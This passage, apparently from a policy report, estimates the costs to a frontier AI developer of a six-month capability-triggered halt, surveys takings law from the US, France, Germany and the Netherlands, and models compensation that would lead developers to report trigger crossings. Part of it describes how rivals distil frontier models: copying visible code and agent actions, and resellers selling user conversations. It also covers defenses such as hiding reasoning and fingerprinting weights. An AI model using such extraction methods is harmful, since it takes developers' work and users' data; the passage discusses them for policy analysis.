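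The agreement is encouraging, but the institute based the 6.5 months on little evidence, mainly experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. The calculation also wouldn't hold if Chinese developers used their chips much more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Measured gaps also vary. Some of the best freely downloadable models are Chinese, and Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months.

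The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States currently leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if all American developers halted. It shows no calculation for this. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese developers would reach today's American level in about 13 months if they had to rely entirely on their own computing power, which is consistent with that estimate. They would probably get there sooner, because they would keep what they had copied and could go on learning from American models already on sale.

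But this one-year grace period applies to the United States as a whole. If only developer A stops, Chinese developers can keep learning from developer B and could match A's best model in six or seven months.

### What followers can still copy

Drafting includes more than distillation. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can also adopt efficiency improvements the leader has already tested, wait until the practice tasks and specialized data that leaders pay a premium for become cheap, read blog posts about promising techniques, or steal secrets. The author therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China.

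American companies have been trying to reduce distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that this and other defenses cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

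Those are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and many of the actions the model takes, such as editing files and running tests. A follower can copy these without seeing the reasoning, then run the code to check which attempts worked. Chinese developers seem to have targeted this kind of work most. ChinaTalk cites a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges that concentrated on software engineering and long tasks.

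A halt already leaves followers less to copy from A. Better defenses would help A keep its lead, particularly if its American rivals had them too.

### Revenue from existing models

A halted developer can keep selling the models it has, but it may lose customers to newer ones, and AI customers can leave easily. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

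New models matter to sales. In one recent quarter, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old. A six-month halt would not necessarily cost it that much, because customers usually switch to a company's newest model when it appears, and many would have kept using the previous one if nothing better had been available. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic named the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as one reason its quarterly growth rose from 48 percent to 132 percent. There were other reasons, so the model's own contribution is unclear.

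The third quarter of 2026 gives a better idea of what happens when rivals have stronger products. Zvi writes that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent that quarter, to $16.8 billion, partly because existing customers were using AI much more. Growth was down from 145 percent, but some of the slowdown may have been seasonal, and the earlier rate couldn't have lasted. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that a typical group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

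A longer halt would be harder to get through, because old models lose value quickly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97 percent in less than two years. A halted leader would have to keep cutting its prices to keep customers who could get better models elsewhere. It could offset part of the lost revenue by making its existing models cheaper to run, if the halt allowed that work.

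### Whether staff would leave

Searches found no reports of researchers leaving Anthropic or OpenAI for a rival because of the 2026 pauses. The case for expecting departures rests mostly on incentives. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that a pause most affects the people who make frontier models more capable. They know valuable secrets, often have high status in the company, and would be welcome at rivals. One commenter adds that shares in the company's future profits could lose much of their value in a pause, which would give staff paid partly in those shares another reason to leave.

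The post recommends warning employees early, planning other projects for them, or even giving them years of paid leave. Another commenter thinks the problem is manageable, because software companies often reorganize large teams, and people who run servers or clean data can keep doing much the same work. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety work in 2026, which suggests that a company can reassign staff on a modest scale.

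Amodei's essay, however, says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. A pause might therefore attract some researchers while driving others off. People who joined to build the most capable model in the world may be less patient, especially after several months. But if the trigger also stops A's rivals, a researcher who leaves for B may soon face a pause there too.

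### Investors and paid-for chips

Anthropic had little trouble raising money after it disclosed its delay. It sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) puts the proceeds at $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, and technology companies invested another $26 billion privately. A delay of a month or two evidently didn't frighten investors much, but they knew that Anthropic had chosen it and could end it, which wouldn't be true of a halt under a trigger.

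Chips are a more certain expense because developers reserve them years ahead. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Some contracts are more flexible. From 2027, Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX lease on 90 days' notice.

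The halted company can recover some of this money by using the chips it reserved for training to run existing models for customers, as the AI Futures Project's version of a pause would require. How much it recovers depends on demand. If customers want more computing power than the company can supply, the extra chips could pay for themselves almost at once. But if customers are leaving for a better model, the company will have spare chips among both those it reserved for training and those it already used to serve customers.

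### Low and high estimates for six months

The following estimates apply this evidence to a six-month halt of developer A, a company about the size of Anthropic. MarketBeat cites an analyst who put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October and expected it to approach $89 billion by December. That is growth of about 15 percent a quarter. Developer A therefore starts with revenue of $20 billion a quarter and, without a halt, would earn $23 billion in the next quarter and $26.4 billion in the following one. It starts seven weeks ahead of developer B, and its existing models stay on sale.

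In the low estimate, the same trigger halts B for just as long when B reaches A's level. A's growth stays normal for three months and then halves, because the interrupted model wouldn't have been on sale until then. In the high estimate, nobody else stops, and A's revenue falls by 10 percent each quarter as customers leave.

Anthropic's computing costs were 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At revenue of $20 billion a quarter, that share would come to $22 billion over six months. The table's estimate for idle chips also assumes that a third of this, or $7.3 billion, is for the halted training, and that any chips A moves to other work earn back their cost.

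| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger stop B? | Yes, for six months | No |
| A's revenue during the halt | $47.7 billion | $34.2 billion |
| Revenue lost | $1.7 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Share of training chips left idle | One quarter | Three quarters |
| Cost of idle chips | $1.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Total loss | $3.5 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Staff | No unusual departures | Some researchers leave, at a cost not counted here |
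| A's position against B | Seven weeks ahead | About five and a half months behind |
| A's lead over Chinese developers | About half remains | Almost none remains |

The low estimate of A's position against B comes from the lead arithmetic given earlier. The high estimate allows for AI speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's claim that each version of Claude helps to build the next. If B's speed keeps doubling every year, then in the six months that A is stopped, B does as much work as it would have done in about 7.2 months at its starting pace. Subtracting A's seven-week lead leaves B about five and a half months ahead.

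For China, the low estimate uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a year to catch up, because the leading American companies have all stopped in that case. The high estimate uses ChinaTalk's gap of six to seven months, because Chinese developers can keep benefiting from B's progress.

The totals are rough because many of the inputs are guesses, including the 10 percent quarterly fall in revenue. If A's revenue in the high estimate stopped growing instead of falling, A would lose $9.5 billion in sales rather than $15.3 billion. The totals also slightly overstate the loss by adding lost revenue to the cost of idle chips, because some of the training on those chips would have produced the model that earned the missing revenue.

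Even the high estimate wouldn't bankrupt a company with Anthropic's reserves. Most of the loss is missed growth rather than spent cash. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent, so with $20 billion in revenue a quarter, its costs over six months would be about $35.6 billion. Revenue of $34.2 billion would leave it $1.4 billion short. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public.

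The lost position could cost A more than the halt. In the high estimate, A restarts with quarterly revenue about $10 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. If A closed that gap at a steady rate over the next six months, it would lose roughly $10 billion more. If the gap did not narrow, A would lose as much in those six months as it had during the halt.

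## When the law requires payment

A loss of $3.5 billion to $20.8 billion would give developer A a good reason to sue. In the United States, the developer would probably lose most of its case, because American courts rarely make the government pay for a temporary safety rule and don't treat a lead over competitors as property. French and German courts have sometimes ordered payment where American ones might not. No court seems to have ruled on a halted AI training run, so these cases apply only by analogy.

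### Who should carry a public burden

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The best-known explanation of this rule comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A company building boats for the Navy failed to finish the job and handed the partly built hulls and leftover materials to the government. Its unpaid suppliers held liens, which are legal claims on goods that last until the goods are paid for. Nobody can enforce a lien against the federal government, so the handover made the liens worthless.

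The Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the suppliers' property. Annenberg Classroom's *Takings Clause* says this extended the clause beyond land to financial interests. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government may not force "some people alone" to bear burdens that "in all fairness and justice" belong to the whole public. A's lawyers would quote him. But almost every regulation burdens some people more than others, and the Armstrong principle doesn't determine which of those losses the public should cover.

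In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman offered two tests in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*. One compares three quantities:

- The efficiency gain is the amount by which a measure's benefits exceed its losses.
- Settlement costs, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* explains, are the costs of measuring people's injuries and getting compensation to them.
- Demoralization costs are the distress of people who go unpaid, together with the production society loses when they and anyone watching become less willing to work or invest.

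The government should pay if settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and refuse if they are higher. If the efficiency gain is smaller than both, it should drop the measure. The compensation itself doesn't count as a cost, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the company.

Suppose a halt has a net benefit of $10 billion and refusing to pay A would discourage $1 billion worth of useful investment. If lawyers and valuers would charge $300 million to settle A's claim, the government should pay A. If they would charge $2 billion because the value of A's lead is disputed, it should refuse. A fund with a fixed formula lowers settlement costs, so payment is worthwhile in more cases.

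Under Michelman's other test, refusing compensation is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that consistently refusing in such cases would, in the long run, put people like him at less risk than consistently paying. A could accept a refusal if the trigger will stop B in the spring and perhaps stop C before A the next time. Each company would sometimes lose from the practice, but would also avoid paying for everyone else's halts. A could hardly accept a refusal if no other company ever had to stop. Michelman concluded that the line courts actually drew between losses that require payment and losses that don't matched neither test.

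### The three factors in American law

A halt leaves A with its chips and model weights, so A would have to claim a "regulatory taking". FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* defines this as a limit on the use of property so severe that the owner essentially can't use it. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that a rule is automatically a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. Courts judge less severe rules by three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978).

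New York had made Grand Central Terminal a landmark and then refused to let the owner put up a 50-story office building above it. The owner demanded compensation and lost. The Court considered these factors:

1. Economic impact, meaning how much the owner lost.
2. Investment-backed expectations, meaning whether the rule upset plans on which the owner had reasonably spent money.
3. The character of the government's action. A physical invasion of property is more likely to be a taking than a program that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life" for the common good.

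The owner could still run the station as it had for decades. It could also transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites, and *Historic Preservation and the Takings Issue* notes that the Court looked favorably on such transfers as a way to reduce the loss. A time credit at restart could help the government in the same way, since a court might count it as reducing A's loss, and it would cost taxpayers nothing.

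A has a weak argument on economic impact. A six-month halt costs it an estimated 3 to 31 percent of its expected revenue. The *Penn Central* opinion cited older cases in which owners lost 75 percent or more of their land's value and received no compensation. Revenue over six months isn't the same as property value, but the comparison favors the government.

A would answer that a court should look only at the interrupted model, which it can't train or use at all. Courts usually resist dividing property up like this. In *Penn Central*, the justices considered the whole site and not just the airspace above the station.

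Courts would be even less likely to count A's lead. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but said that "the activity of making a profit" is not. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, the Court called lost future profits a slender basis for a claim.

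### Temporary bans and harmless trees

The main American case on temporary bans concerns land around Lake Tahoe. A regional agency halted construction there for 32 months while it wrote a plan to keep runoff out of the lake. The landowners wanted a fixed rule that any ban on all use, however short, is a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. One reason, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), was that it would also cover normal delays in getting a building permit.

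Whether a temporary ban requires payment therefore depends on the case. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court shies away from giving landowners more rights* quotes the answer as "neither 'yes, always' nor 'no, never'". The majority thought that a ban of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but it accepted this one because the trial court had found the delay reasonable. The dissenters also counted later restrictions and thought a wait of nearly six years required payment, according to the California Planning & Development Report.

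Two of the majority's reasons apply poorly to an AI halt. The majority reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends, but a model that was the best in the world in January may be ordinary by July. It also thought that a temporary ban on land development was less likely to single out individual owners, but a halt that applies only to the leading developer stops one company. I think these are A's best arguments under American law.

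The government would rely on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried cedar rust, a fungus that does little harm to cedars but ruins nearby apple trees. The owners could recover the cost of felling and keep the wood, but they received nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order unanimously. The Court reasoned that doing nothing would have let the orchards die, so Virginia had to choose which owners would lose and could save the more valuable industry. The cedar owners hadn't been careless, so on this reasoning A could be diligent and still have no right to payment.

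In another case, the owners lost even though their property threatened nobody. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered American gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. According to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the mines had seven days to stop using materials for development work and 60 days to stop nearly everything else. The order lasted almost three years. The Court refused compensation because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines, and because everyone had to make sacrifices in wartime. The order was close to a halt aimed at one industry, though a peacetime court might be less willing to excuse the government from paying.

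### Trade secrets

A's strongest claim would concern what it learns during the halt. Pesticide makers have to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used some of it to approve competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The law guaranteed secrecy from 1972 to 1978, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the EPA used data submitted in those years for its competitors. It had no such claim for later data, because by then the law gave applicants notice that the agency might use what they submitted.

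An AI regulator would do something very similar if it accepted A's safety method and then let B rely on it. Pesticide law required the later applicant to offer the earlier one payment, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. A similar rule for AI would make B pay for the research A had to do because it was halted. Musser recommends arbitration for AI disclosure rules more generally, because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. He also suggests that regulators not promise secrecy. But some scholars think the government can't make a company give up its secrets as a condition of getting a license.

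Publishing A's method would be riskier for the government than passing it to B for a fee. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. xAI made a similar argument against a California law on disclosing training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the California law because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed.

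The government would also have to pay if it took A's property outright. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to seize 50 percent of the stock of major AI companies obvious confiscation. By the same reasoning, although a government could halt A without payment, it would have to pay A's owners if it forced them to give half the company to a pooled project.

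### France, Germany and the Netherlands

To protect dairy farmers, the French parliament in 1934 banned cream substitutes that weren't made entirely from milk. The law named no company, but it forced La Fleurette to stop making Gradine, a mixture of milk, peanut oil and egg yolk. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, awarded La Fleurette compensation. Nobody had alleged that Gradine was dangerous, and nothing suggested that parliament wanted the company to bear the burden. The court therefore held that the community should bear it, having created the burden in the general interest.

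This is close to the Armstrong principle, and the case resembles a trigger that is worded generally but stops one company in practice. French courts have since set demanding conditions for payment. The loss must be serious, fall on only a few people, and go beyond the ordinary hazards of the business. Parliament can also exclude payment in the law itself, in which case A might lose its claim.

Germany's nuclear exit shows how a court can separate different parts of a loss. In late 2010 Germany extended the lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed that decision and passed a law setting fixed closing dates, the last of them in 2022. Several operators complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 2016 that most of the law was valid. The court held that the law was not an expropriation, because the government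 had restricted the use of the plants without acquiring them, and that the legislature could respond to Fukushima without new evidence about German reactors.

The court still found that the law lacked adequate compensation for two kinds of loss:

- Production allowances. A 2002 law had given each plant an amount of electricity that it could still produce. The fixed dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use part of theirs.
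- Wasted investment. Some operators had spent money on their plants between the extension and its reversal, relying on the longer lives.

The court required no compensation for the 12 extra years themselves, because the operators hadn't earned them and the government had granted them for political reasons. After its first attempt to fix the law proved inadequate, the government settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

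RWE had received some of its allowances in 2002 for dropping a lawsuit over a closed reactor, which partly explains why the court protected those allowances. Similarly, if a government gave A a guaranteed restart place in exchange for not suing, then canceled it because a Chinese developer was catching up, A would have a better claim over the broken bargain than over the halt.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, the District Court of The Hague refused compensation to two coal plant operators, RWE and Uniper, in November 2022. A law of December 2019 had banned burning coal for electricity but gave the newest power stations until 2030. The companies, whose plants had opened only a few years before the law, claimed compensation under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. The court held that they could have foreseen, when they decided to build, that governments might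 restrict coal plants to reduce emissions. They also had a ten-year transition in which to adapt, for instance by burning biomass. These were first-instance judgments, so they have less authority than the French and German rulings. They also show only what the law required. A government can still choose to pay, as Germany did with its own coal operators.

### Applying the cases to an AI halt

The table compares the cases that most resemble a halt on the four points that would probably matter most to developer A.

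| Case | Length | Who had to stop | Notice | Danger to others | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Tahoe | 32 months | Landowners in the area | Not decisive | Runoff into the lake | Not automatic |
| Virginia cedars | Permanent | Cedar owners near orchards | Not decisive | Fungus | Felling costs only |
| American gold mines | Almost 3 years | One industry | 7 to 60 days | None | None |
| La Fleurette | Permanent | One company, in practice | Not decisive | None alleged | Yes |
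| German reactors | Permanent | A few operators | Reversal of a recent promise | Accident risk | For part of the loss |
| Dutch coal plants | Permanent | A few operators | 10 years | Emissions | None |

*Is the halt temporary?* A six-month halt is much shorter than the one at Lake Tahoe, and A can keep selling its older models. A's claim would be stronger if the halt lasted more than a year, or if the auditors left a finished safety case unread for months. Since a halt under a trigger has no fixed end date, A might not know at first whether it had a strong claim. The government could protect itself by setting deadlines for the auditors and recording the reason for each extension.

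*Was the company singled out?* A trigger that also stops B three months later would look like a general rule. A's position would be stronger if officials had set the threshold just below A's latest test result, or had exempted B without a safety reason. Comparing itself with foreign competitors probably wouldn't help A, since a court would compare it with other companies under the same law. Even a law that names a company doesn't necessarily require payment. Congress named TikTok in the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and Marien argues in *TakeTok* that bans on foreign web services require no compensation.

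A's claim is weaker if it had notice of the threshold before it invested. If Congress publishes a threshold in 2027 and A buys chips for a larger training run in 2028, A took a known risk. American courts don't treat notice as a complete defense. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court let a man challenge a rule that was already in force when he acquired his land. A would have a stronger claim if a regulator approved its training plan in March, A spent $2 billion on equipment it couldn't use for anything else, and the regulator lowered the threshold in July. On the German court's reasoning, A could claim the wasted $2 billion but probably not the profit it had hoped to make.

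A license to train might weaken A's position further. In October 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a $50 billion lawsuit over government operations that keep a company from using its radio spectrum. The department argued that a spectrum license carries no property rights (Neenan, 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*). If courts agree, the government could make the same argument about a license to train AI.

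*Did the company create the hazard?* A government with good evidence that A's model can break into secure networks could rely on *Miller*, and perhaps on the rule that some emergency measures need no compensation. A safety margin in the threshold wouldn't necessarily weaken its case, since the German court let the legislature act without new evidence of danger. A would have a stronger argument if the tests were faulty, if the same ability was already on sale elsewhere, or if officials stopped it for a reason unrelated to its model, as they did with the gold mines.

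### The June 2026 order

The export order against Anthropic raised the same four questions, though it wasn't a halt under a capability trigger. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and its two models were offline for 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress none was required to.

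*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. It noted reports that the government didn't plan to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government did ask OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to approved partners, but this was only a request.

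Anthropic would have had good arguments about notice and being singled out, and at least a reasonable one about the hazard. A claim for compensation would still probably have failed, because 18 days is very short and its other models stayed on sale. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* describes a lawsuit by Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers. Legion argued that AI moves so fast that a company can never recover the ground it loses while a model is unavailable. A leading developer that was halted would make the same argument about its lead, and a court used to land cases might find that loss hard to value.

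### Where law and fairness differ

A court that refuses A's claim decides only that the law does not require the government to pay. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority expressly left any general rule of payment for short delays to legislatures, so Congress could still set up a compensation fund if it thought one fair. Congress might have good reason to do so if A had done everything possible for safety and foreign developers had then taken its place, though neither fact would count for much under *Miller*.

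The law can also require payment when fairness does not. Suppose A rushed toward the threshold, neglected its safety work and then found a good method during the halt. Many people would think it deserved no sympathy. But if the regulator had promised to keep the method secret and then gave it to B, A might be entitled to payment under *Monsanto*, however careless it had been.

The timing also differs. The Lake Tahoe landowners spent 18 years in litigation, and Germany settled with its nuclear operators ten years after ordering the closures. A frontier developer can lose first place within weeks, so even if A won a lawsuit, the money would arrive too late to help it keep its researchers or customers.

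## How compensation changes what developers do

Even where the law doesn't require it, a government may decide to compensate a halted developer, because the promise of payment changes what developers do before a halt. A company near the trigger usually learns what its model can do before anyone else does. If a halt would cost it billions of dollars without compensation, it has a reason to test less, interpret borderline results in its own favor or conceal that its model has crossed the trigger. But if the payment exceeds the loss, stopping becomes profitable and developers will race to be the first to stop. The right amount is therefore somewhere between nothing and the full loss.

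### The range of payments that works

Suppose developer A knows that its model has crossed the trigger, and it can report this or hide it. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is A's loss from a halt.
- *q* is the chance that inspectors find a hidden crossing.
- *F* is the fine for hiding one.
- *K* is the compensation for a company that reports.

If A reports, it loses *V* and receives *K*, so its net cost is *V* − *K*. If A hides the crossing and inspectors find it, A has to stop anyway, pays the fine and gets no compensation. If they don't find it, A loses nothing. Hiding therefore costs *q*(*V* + *F*) on average, and reporting is at least as cheap when

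*V* − *K* ≤ *q*(*V* + *F*), or equivalently *K* ≥ (1 − *q*)*V* − *qF*.

A halt is never profitable as long as *K* is less than *V*.

If stopping would lose A $10 billion, and hiding the crossing carries a 50 percent chance of discovery, which would bring the same loss plus a $4 billion fine, then hiding costs A $7 billion on average. The payment must therefore be at least $3 billion, so that stopping costs A no more than hiding. It must also stay below $10 billion, so that A doesn't profit from stopping; a payment of $12 billion, for example, would leave A $2 billion ahead. If only the first company to cross received the money, A and B would be competing for a prize, and in the racing model described earlier, a bigger prize makes teams less careful.

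Better detection lowers the payment needed. This table keeps the same loss and fine.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of hiding | Smallest payment that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.4 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 30% | $4.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 50% | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| 70% | $9.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 80% | $11.2 billion | None |

If the chance of discovery were above about 71 percent, A would report without any payment. At a 50 percent chance, raising the fine to $10 billion would also make payment unnecessary. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, so that a company can't treat a breach as an ordinary business expense. They also describe ways to make cheating harder. Testers could use questions that never appear in training data, keep some of their methods private, and check that the model a company releases is the one they examined,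 for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

The upper limit needs a qualification because a company that has fallen behind may gain from an industry-wide halt. Alaga and Schuett note that such a company might want to trigger a pause to catch up. If it would gain, its *V* is negative and even a small payment would add to its profit, so a fund would do better to pay it nothing.

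### Companies that avoid finding out

The fine applies to a company that knew about the crossing. A company that never ran the right test can say it didn't know, and the halt fund would still cover it because the fund forgives honest mistakes. With a payment of $4 billion, testing and reporting would cost A $6 billion for certain. Not testing would cost A $6 billion only if an auditor later found the crossing, or $3 billion on average. No payment below *V* would make testing the better choice for A, because A would always rather risk the loss than take it for certain.

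So payment can make a company report what it knows, but it can't make the company run tests. The law has to require them, and the fund should pay only companies that ran them properly. If A loses its compensation for failing to test but pays no fine, the smallest payment that works rises from $3 billion to $5 billion. Fining A as much for skipping tests as for hiding results would bring it back to $3 billion.

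### When the loss is uncertain

If A and the regulator are equally unsure of the loss, and A cares only about averages, they can use the expected loss in the formula. But A will usually know more, such as how close its safety case is to completion and which customers are thinking of leaving. Suppose the regulator knows only that the loss is between $6 billion and $14 billion. A company that expects to lose $14 billion will report only if the payment is at least $5 billion, and a company that expects to lose $6 billion will profit from a halt if the payment is more than $6 billion. The range of payments that would lead either company to report without letting it profit from a halt has therefore shrunk from $7 billion wide to $1 billion.

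When companies' losses differ widely, there can be no payment that works for all of them. The earlier estimates put the loss from a six-month halt at $3.5 billion to $20.8 billion. With the same fine and chance of discovery, the payment would have to be at least $8.4 billion for a company facing the high loss and below $3.5 billion for one facing the low loss. One payment could meet both conditions only if the chance of discovery rose to about 70 percent.

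Much of the difference between those estimates depends on whether the trigger also stops B, which the regulator knows. If it does, and the loss is $3.5 billion, A will report without any payment. If B can carry on, A needs $8.4 billion to report. The illustrative halt fund would pay at most $2 billion, so in that case inspectors would have to find about 76 percent of hidden crossings. Extending the trigger to A's rivals may therefore do more to encourage honest reporting than any fund of a plausible size.

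The regulator could also pay a share of the loss instead of a fixed sum. Paying half of A's proven loss would make reporting worthwhile anywhere in the range from $3.5 billion to $20.8 billion, and stopping would never be profitable. However, the loss would be difficult to prove, and A would have a reason to make it larger.

### Moral hazard before the halt

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied this problem for land that the government takes for public projects. They found that paying no compensation is efficient when the government's decision doesn't depend on how owners use their land. Full compensation is inefficient in that case because an owner who expects it may build a house that the government will soon demolish for a planned road.

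An AI developer could do something similar with chips. Suppose A is considering spending $2 billion on chips that will earn $3 billion if its training run goes ahead and nothing if a halt stops it. If a halt is 50 percent likely, the chips will earn $1.5 billion on average, less than they cost, so buying them is a waste. If the government pays A's full lost earnings, A gets $3 billion either way and buys the chips. If the government pays half, A expects $2.25 billion and still buys them. Keeping the payment below *V* prevents A from profiting from the halt, but A may still spend too much beforehand.

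A fixed sum avoids this, since A receives the same amount whether or not it buys the chips, but it may not match A's loss. A reasonable compromise between a fixed sum and a share of the loss is to base the payment on something A can't easily inflate at the last minute, such as its revenue in the previous year. The illustrative halt fund pays a share of standing costs, which also rewards wasteful spending, so the fund should cover only costs in a budget that A filed well before it approached the trigger.

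Blume and colleagues also considered projects where investors' choices affect the government's decision, and found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. An AI halt fits this case better, because A's speed and safety work partly determine whether it has to stop. A could also make a halt more harmful, for example by persuading hospitals to depend on its next model, and it would have more reason to try this if it would get no compensation.

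Compensation also affects the government's incentives. Officials who count only what appears in their budget may order too many halts if they don't have to compensate developers. Blume and colleagues call this fiscal illusion and find that extra compensation may be needed to correct it. For AI, the opposite mistake seems at least as likely. The main benefit of a halt, preventing a disaster, doesn't appear in the budget either, so a regulator that has to pay billions for each halt might order too few.

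Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the original result, arguing that landowners invest efficiently under any compensation rule. But the landowners in his model also authorize how much land the government acquires, so they are more like an industry that writes its own halt rules than a company facing a regulator.

### Kaplow's case against relief

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes a broader objection in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argues that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like any other uncertainty. Markets normally determine how far people protect themselves against a risk and how far they stay exposed to it, and Kaplow thinks this also works better than government relief when the law changes. He points out that governments are inconsistent, since they offer no relief when courts change liability rules but often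 do after tax reforms, deregulation and takings of property.

Kaplow's *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* formally models exemptions for existing activities and gradual phase-ins as well as cash. It finds all of them inefficient, even when private insurance has its own moral hazard, because relief protects people from some of the effects of their choices. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed place at restart would be no better than cash. Like the earlier argument from notice, this argument leaves A to prepare for a halt at its own expense.

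However, private insurance against a halt might be hard to find. A knows its test results better than an insurer does, so the companies closest to the trigger would be the most eager to buy it, and insurers would have to charge everyone more.

I think the stronger reply is that the government needs A's help to find out whether the rule applies, because a developer can hide a test result in a way that a homeowner can't hide a house from road builders. Compensation then gives A a reason to report the result as well as softening its loss, and that may be worth some wasted investment. Kaplow's objection is still a good reason to keep the payment small. In the first example, $4 billion would be better than $9 billion, since either payment makes reporting worthwhile and the larger one protects A from more of the consequences of its own decisions.

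### What governments learned from paying for culled poultry

Governments have long faced the same two problems with animal disease. Farmers are usually the first to see that their birds are sick, and those who hide an outbreak endanger their neighbors' flocks. But if compensation is too generous, farmers have less reason to keep the disease out.

The United States pays the fair market value of birds that officials destroy because of avian influenza. For birds already infected, this payment (*K*) can exceed what the farmer loses from the cull (*V*), because most of them would soon have died anyway.

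Some schemes pay only for birds that are healthy when officials cull them. This removes the excess payment and rewards a quick report. A farmer with 100,000 birds worth $10 each would receive $980,000 by reporting when 2 percent are sick, but only $400,000 by waiting until 60 percent are. But a farmer who discovers the disease late, when almost every bird is sick, gains little by reporting it. An AI fund could similarly reduce A's payment for each week that A trained past the trigger, while keeping a minimum payment so that A would still gain by reporting late.

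American officials tightened their conditions for compensation in stages. The Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) recounts that, during the 2014–2015 outbreak, the government at first paid farms in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan (precautions to keep disease out). From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had a plan and were following it. A 2018 rule added an audit at least every two years, but auditors looked mainly at paperwork.

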